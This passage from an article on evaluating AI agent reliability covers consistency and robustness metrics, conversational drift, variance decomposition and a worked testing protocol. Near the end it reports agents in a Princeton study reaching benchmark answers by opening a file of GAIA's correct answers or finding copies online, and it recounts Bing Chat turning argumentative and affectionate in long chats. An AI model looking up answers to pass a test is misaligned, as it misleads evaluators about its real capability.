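This lowers GPT-5.5's outcome consistency from 0.71 to 0.64. Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs disagree, so at 0.64 about 18 percent of pairs of runs would reach different results.

Small benchmarks add further uncertainty. With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04. If 70 percent of tasks score 1 and the rest split evenly between the two lower values, the standard error over 26 tasks is about 0.07. Assuming independent results, two agents' scores on τ-bench would have to differ by roughly 0.2 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

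### Prompt robustness as a ratio

Prompt robustness is the average accuracy on paraphrases divided by the average accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. Gains and losses on individual tasks can therefore cancel out. This happened for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, so the model would have received a perfect score of 1.

On the dashboard, for example, the agent with the lowest outcome consistency (0.55) has the highest prompt robustness (0.96). After correction for the number of runs, two attempts by this agent at the same prompt would have different results about 28 percent of the time. Its answers to paraphrases can hardly be more stable than that, yet its prompt robustness is almost perfect because it is a ratio of averages.

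For the same loss, the ratio is also lower when an agent starts from a lower level. A drop of ten percentage points gives a score of 0.88 to an agent that starts at 80 percent and 0.50 to one that starts at 20 percent.

Some paraphrases change the task. The main results use "naturalistic" rewrites, which include typing errors, abbreviations and asides. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewrite mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent can skip two reasoning steps. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve the meaning when rewriting, but the only filtering they describe removed formatting and very short texts.

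The researchers could instead estimate paraphrase variance from the runs they already have, if the original wording is about as noisy as the others.

### Nothing by turn

None of the 12 metrics tracks change during a conversation. A τ-bench task involves many turns, but its grading program checks only the final state of the airline's database. An agent that becomes less accurate after turn 20 could get the same score as one that is equally unreliable at every turn.

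Rabanser and colleagues discuss an early case of drift. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became argumentative and declared its affection for users in long conversations, until Microsoft limited conversation length. The researchers believe consistency metrics would have detected this. But those metrics compare one run with another, so a chatbot whose persona changed the same way every time would score well. Detecting the change requires comparing late turns with early ones. The researchers list error accumulation over long sessions as future work.

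### Two objections to measuring reliability

While agents still fail, reliability is worth measuring separately, because agents with equal accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, but only for a model that never fails. They reply that current agents are far from that point and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks.

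Average accuracy limits how large such differences can be. If an agent's average accuracy is A, its true outcome consistency can't be lower than (2A − 1)², the value it would have if every task had the same success rate.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

The researchers' reply is convincing for agents with 80 percent accuracy, because their consistency could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99 percent, accuracy leaves little room for consistency to vary, so the objection is nearly right, at least for repeated runs on that benchmark. The objection doesn't extend to new wordings or longer conversations, because high accuracy on one set of prompts doesn't limit how much results can vary elsewhere.

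The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool isn't useful if it offers the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries several routes to a solution may cope better with obstacles. The researchers reply that users can ignore or reweight a metric that conflicts with their purpose. They also distinguish assistants from systems that act alone. A programmer can use a coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks because she checks its work, but the same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without review.

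This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for an overall score, because if the right weights depend on the use, equal weights suit few users.

### Larger models

Larger models are more stable under some kinds of change but not others. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones when a task was repeated, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Consistent failure could also explain part of the result, since weak agents fail many tasks every time. Comparing only tasks that both models sometimes solve would help separate these explanations. However, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors on factual questions, and models with more parameters gave steadier answers to personality questionnaires.

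Model size seems to help more with rewording. Robustness generally rose with model size in the Princeton study, and the smallest Qwen 3 model had the highest mismatch rate on both maths benchmarks when Faghih's team reworded the problems. But accuracy and prompt robustness are weakly correlated on the dashboard, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily less sensitive to wording.

The effect of model size over many turns depends on the task. When users supplied a task in pieces, larger and smaller models lost a similar share of their accuracy. In the running-total experiment, greater size protected models from the effects of length, but not from the effects of their own earlier errors.

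Long tasks can also separate models that look equal on short ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B succeeded on 74.7 and 75.8 percent of short tasks, but that Llama led by 20 points on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on short tasks, 94.9 percent, but came fourth on the longest with 66.7 percent.

The gap between Llama and Qwen could have widened without drift. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell geometrically with the number of dependent steps in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, as it would if each step had a constant chance of success. At constant success rates of 99 and 98 percent per step, two models would complete 61 and 36 percent of 50-step tasks. But constant rates can't explain GLM-4.5 Air's fall in the ranking, because the model with the highest rate per step would lead at every length. Either GLM-4.5 Air's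 rate fell as tasks got longer, or the long tasks required different skills.

The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats it as an open question whether reliability on long tasks improves predictably. Newer models can complete longer tasks, but this trend in capability across generations doesn't show how one model's reliability changes with task length.

### Which source of variation to sample

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) review how engineers could apply established reliability methods to AI. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. That evidence may no longer apply once the model, prompt or tools change. They consider average task success the least informative kind of evidence. They cite Srinivasan's work in recommending variance components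 to check whether an apparent difference between agents comes from particular tasks.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show how this works. They analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks using generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that divides variation in scores among its sources. One source is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. On one benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models is

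σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT / n_T + σ²_MS / n_S + σ²_e / (n_T n_S))

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MT reflects models doing better on some tasks than others, σ²_MS reflects models doing better with some scaffolds than others, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. There are n_T tasks and n_S scaffolds. The formula gives 1 if the ranking would be the same with any other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

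Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by n_T. If σ²_MS is as large as σ²_M and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + ½), or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. On the real benchmarks, unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. The Princeton profile uses one scaffold for each benchmark, so its results are better evidence about those systems than about the models themselves.

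The same reasoning applies to wordings and conversations. Running one wording a thousand times doesn't show how a model responds to other wordings, and testing a thousand wordings at turn 1 doesn't show how it responds at turn 40. Existing leaderboards can't provide the missing data because they rarely run the same model, scaffold and task more than once. Hardy and colleagues therefore couldn't separate run-to-run noise from the other remaining variation.

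### A worked protocol

An evaluator could combine the measures for a chatbot in the following design.

| Factor | Number | What it allows the evaluator to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | Differences in difficulty |
| Wordings of each question | 4 | Paraphrase variance |
| Runs of each wording | 3 | Run-to-run noise |
| Conversation depths | Turns 1, 10 and 40 | Drift |
| Dates | Every release | Version change |

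Each date requires 200 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 7,200 graded answers. To create the histories, the evaluator runs 20 ordinary conversations of 39 turns, in which the model responds to scripted user messages. This takes another 780 calls, for a total of 7,980. The evaluator then copies each conversation as it stood after 9 turns and after 39 turns, and adds one test question to each copy so that the questions don't affect one another.

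Long prompts account for most of the cost. If a turn averages 300 tokens and a question averages 100, the graded prompts contain about 35 million tokens, and 80 percent of those tokens are in the prompts for questions asked at turn 40. An evaluator with less money could save by asking only a quarter of the questions at turn 40.

This design tests whether a conversation changes the answer to a self-contained question. It won't detect errors in work that builds up over many turns, such as keeping a stock record, or the drop in performance when a user supplies a task in pieces. Each of those needs its own set of tasks, along with versions that give the same information in a single message for comparison.

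### Estimating the components

An evaluator who runs every wording several times can divide the variance into three parts instead of two. Averages still contain some noise from the level below, so the evaluator subtracts it. Suppose accuracy at turn 1 is 80 percent and the sample variances are as follows.

| Source | Observed variance | Subtract | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of the same wording | 0.050 | Nothing | 0.050 |
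| Averages of a question's four wordings | 0.047 | 0.050 / 3 | 0.030 |
| Averages of the 200 questions | 0.092 | 0.030 / 4 + 0.050 / 12 | 0.080 |

The components add up to 0.16, the variance of a single answer at 80 percent accuracy. Half of that variance comes from differences between questions, 19 percent from wording and 31 percent from run-to-run noise.

These figures also determine the margin of error. For Q questions, W wordings and R runs, the variance of average accuracy is

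σ²_question / Q + σ²_wording / (QW) + σ²_run / (QWR)

This gives a 95 percent interval of about ±4.2 percentage points. Using the 2,400 calls on 2,400 different questions would narrow it to ±1.6 points, but the evaluator could not measure how much wording or noise affects the answers.

Repeating questions is more useful for comparing versions of a model. When both versions answer the same wordings of the same questions, differences in difficulty cancel, and if the update changed nothing, only run-to-run noise remains. The interval for the difference between versions is then about ±1.3 points, compared with ±4.4 if each version answers each question once. These intervals apply only to the 200 questions in the set. A claim about other questions also has to allow for the update helping on some and hurting on others.

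The evaluator chooses conversation depths and test dates rather than sampling them at random, and so should report accuracy at each one instead of a variance across them. It also helps to show how a loss is distributed across questions. If accuracy falls from 80 percent at turn 1 to 74 percent at turn 40, the model may have become slightly less reliable on every question, or it may have gone from always right to always wrong on 6 percent of them.

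The interval at turn 40 must account for answers that share a conversation history. Each of the 20 conversations precedes 120 graded answers, and one conversation that has gone wrong could affect all 120. The evaluator can recalculate the result many times, each time with random samples of both the conversations and the questions, and take the interval from the spread of the results.

### Comparing one release with the next

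The record for each release should contain average and strict accuracy at each depth, the wording and noise components, and an interval for each figure. The evaluator estimates strict accuracy from several runs by multiplying the success rates of a question's four wordings, then averaging the products over questions. This gives the chance that four users, each with a different wording, would all get correct answers, and it doesn't depend on the number of runs.

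Clustering can make a trend look more certain than it is. Pan and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars in California, where companies had to report each time a test car left autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's rate per mile fell by about 2 percent a month. A model that treats the events as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which makes the improvement look nearly significant. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Accounting for the extra variation raises the standard error to 1.6 points, which leaves the trend statistically indistinguishable from zero. Errors that cluster within conversations would have the same effect on a chatbot's record.

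Changes to the test can also look like changes in the model. While revising their study, the Princeton researchers found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's correct answers or find copies of the benchmark online. An agent that looks up an answer will tend to succeed in every run, however the question is worded, so a leak raises stability as well as accuracy. Fixing the leak may lower both, even if the model is the same. After any change to the questions, software or grader, the evaluator therefore has to either rerun older models or start a new series.

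Some questions should stay private and unchanged so that scores can be compared across releases. As models approach 100 percent on these questions, the evaluator can add harder ones and test at least one release on both sets to link the old scores to the new.

### What a single score hides

Suppose two releases have the following results.

| Measure | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at turn 1 | 80% | 88% |
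| Strict accuracy at turn 1 | 66% | 78% |
| Accuracy at turn 10 | 79% | 78% |
| Accuracy at turn 40 | 77% | 58% |
| Average of the four | 75.5% | 75.5% |

Release B is better for a search box that answers one question at a time, and release A is much better for an hour-long tutoring session, but the average gives no reason to choose one over the other.

The Princeton dashboard contains a real tie of this kind. The agents in tenth and eleventh place both have an overall reliability of 0.76.

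| Score | Tenth | Eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27.6% | 46.7% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Predictability | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The tenth agent handles broken tools and new wordings better, but it completes far fewer tasks and is worse at judging its own success. An operator with dependable tools and human reviewers would probably prefer the eleventh.
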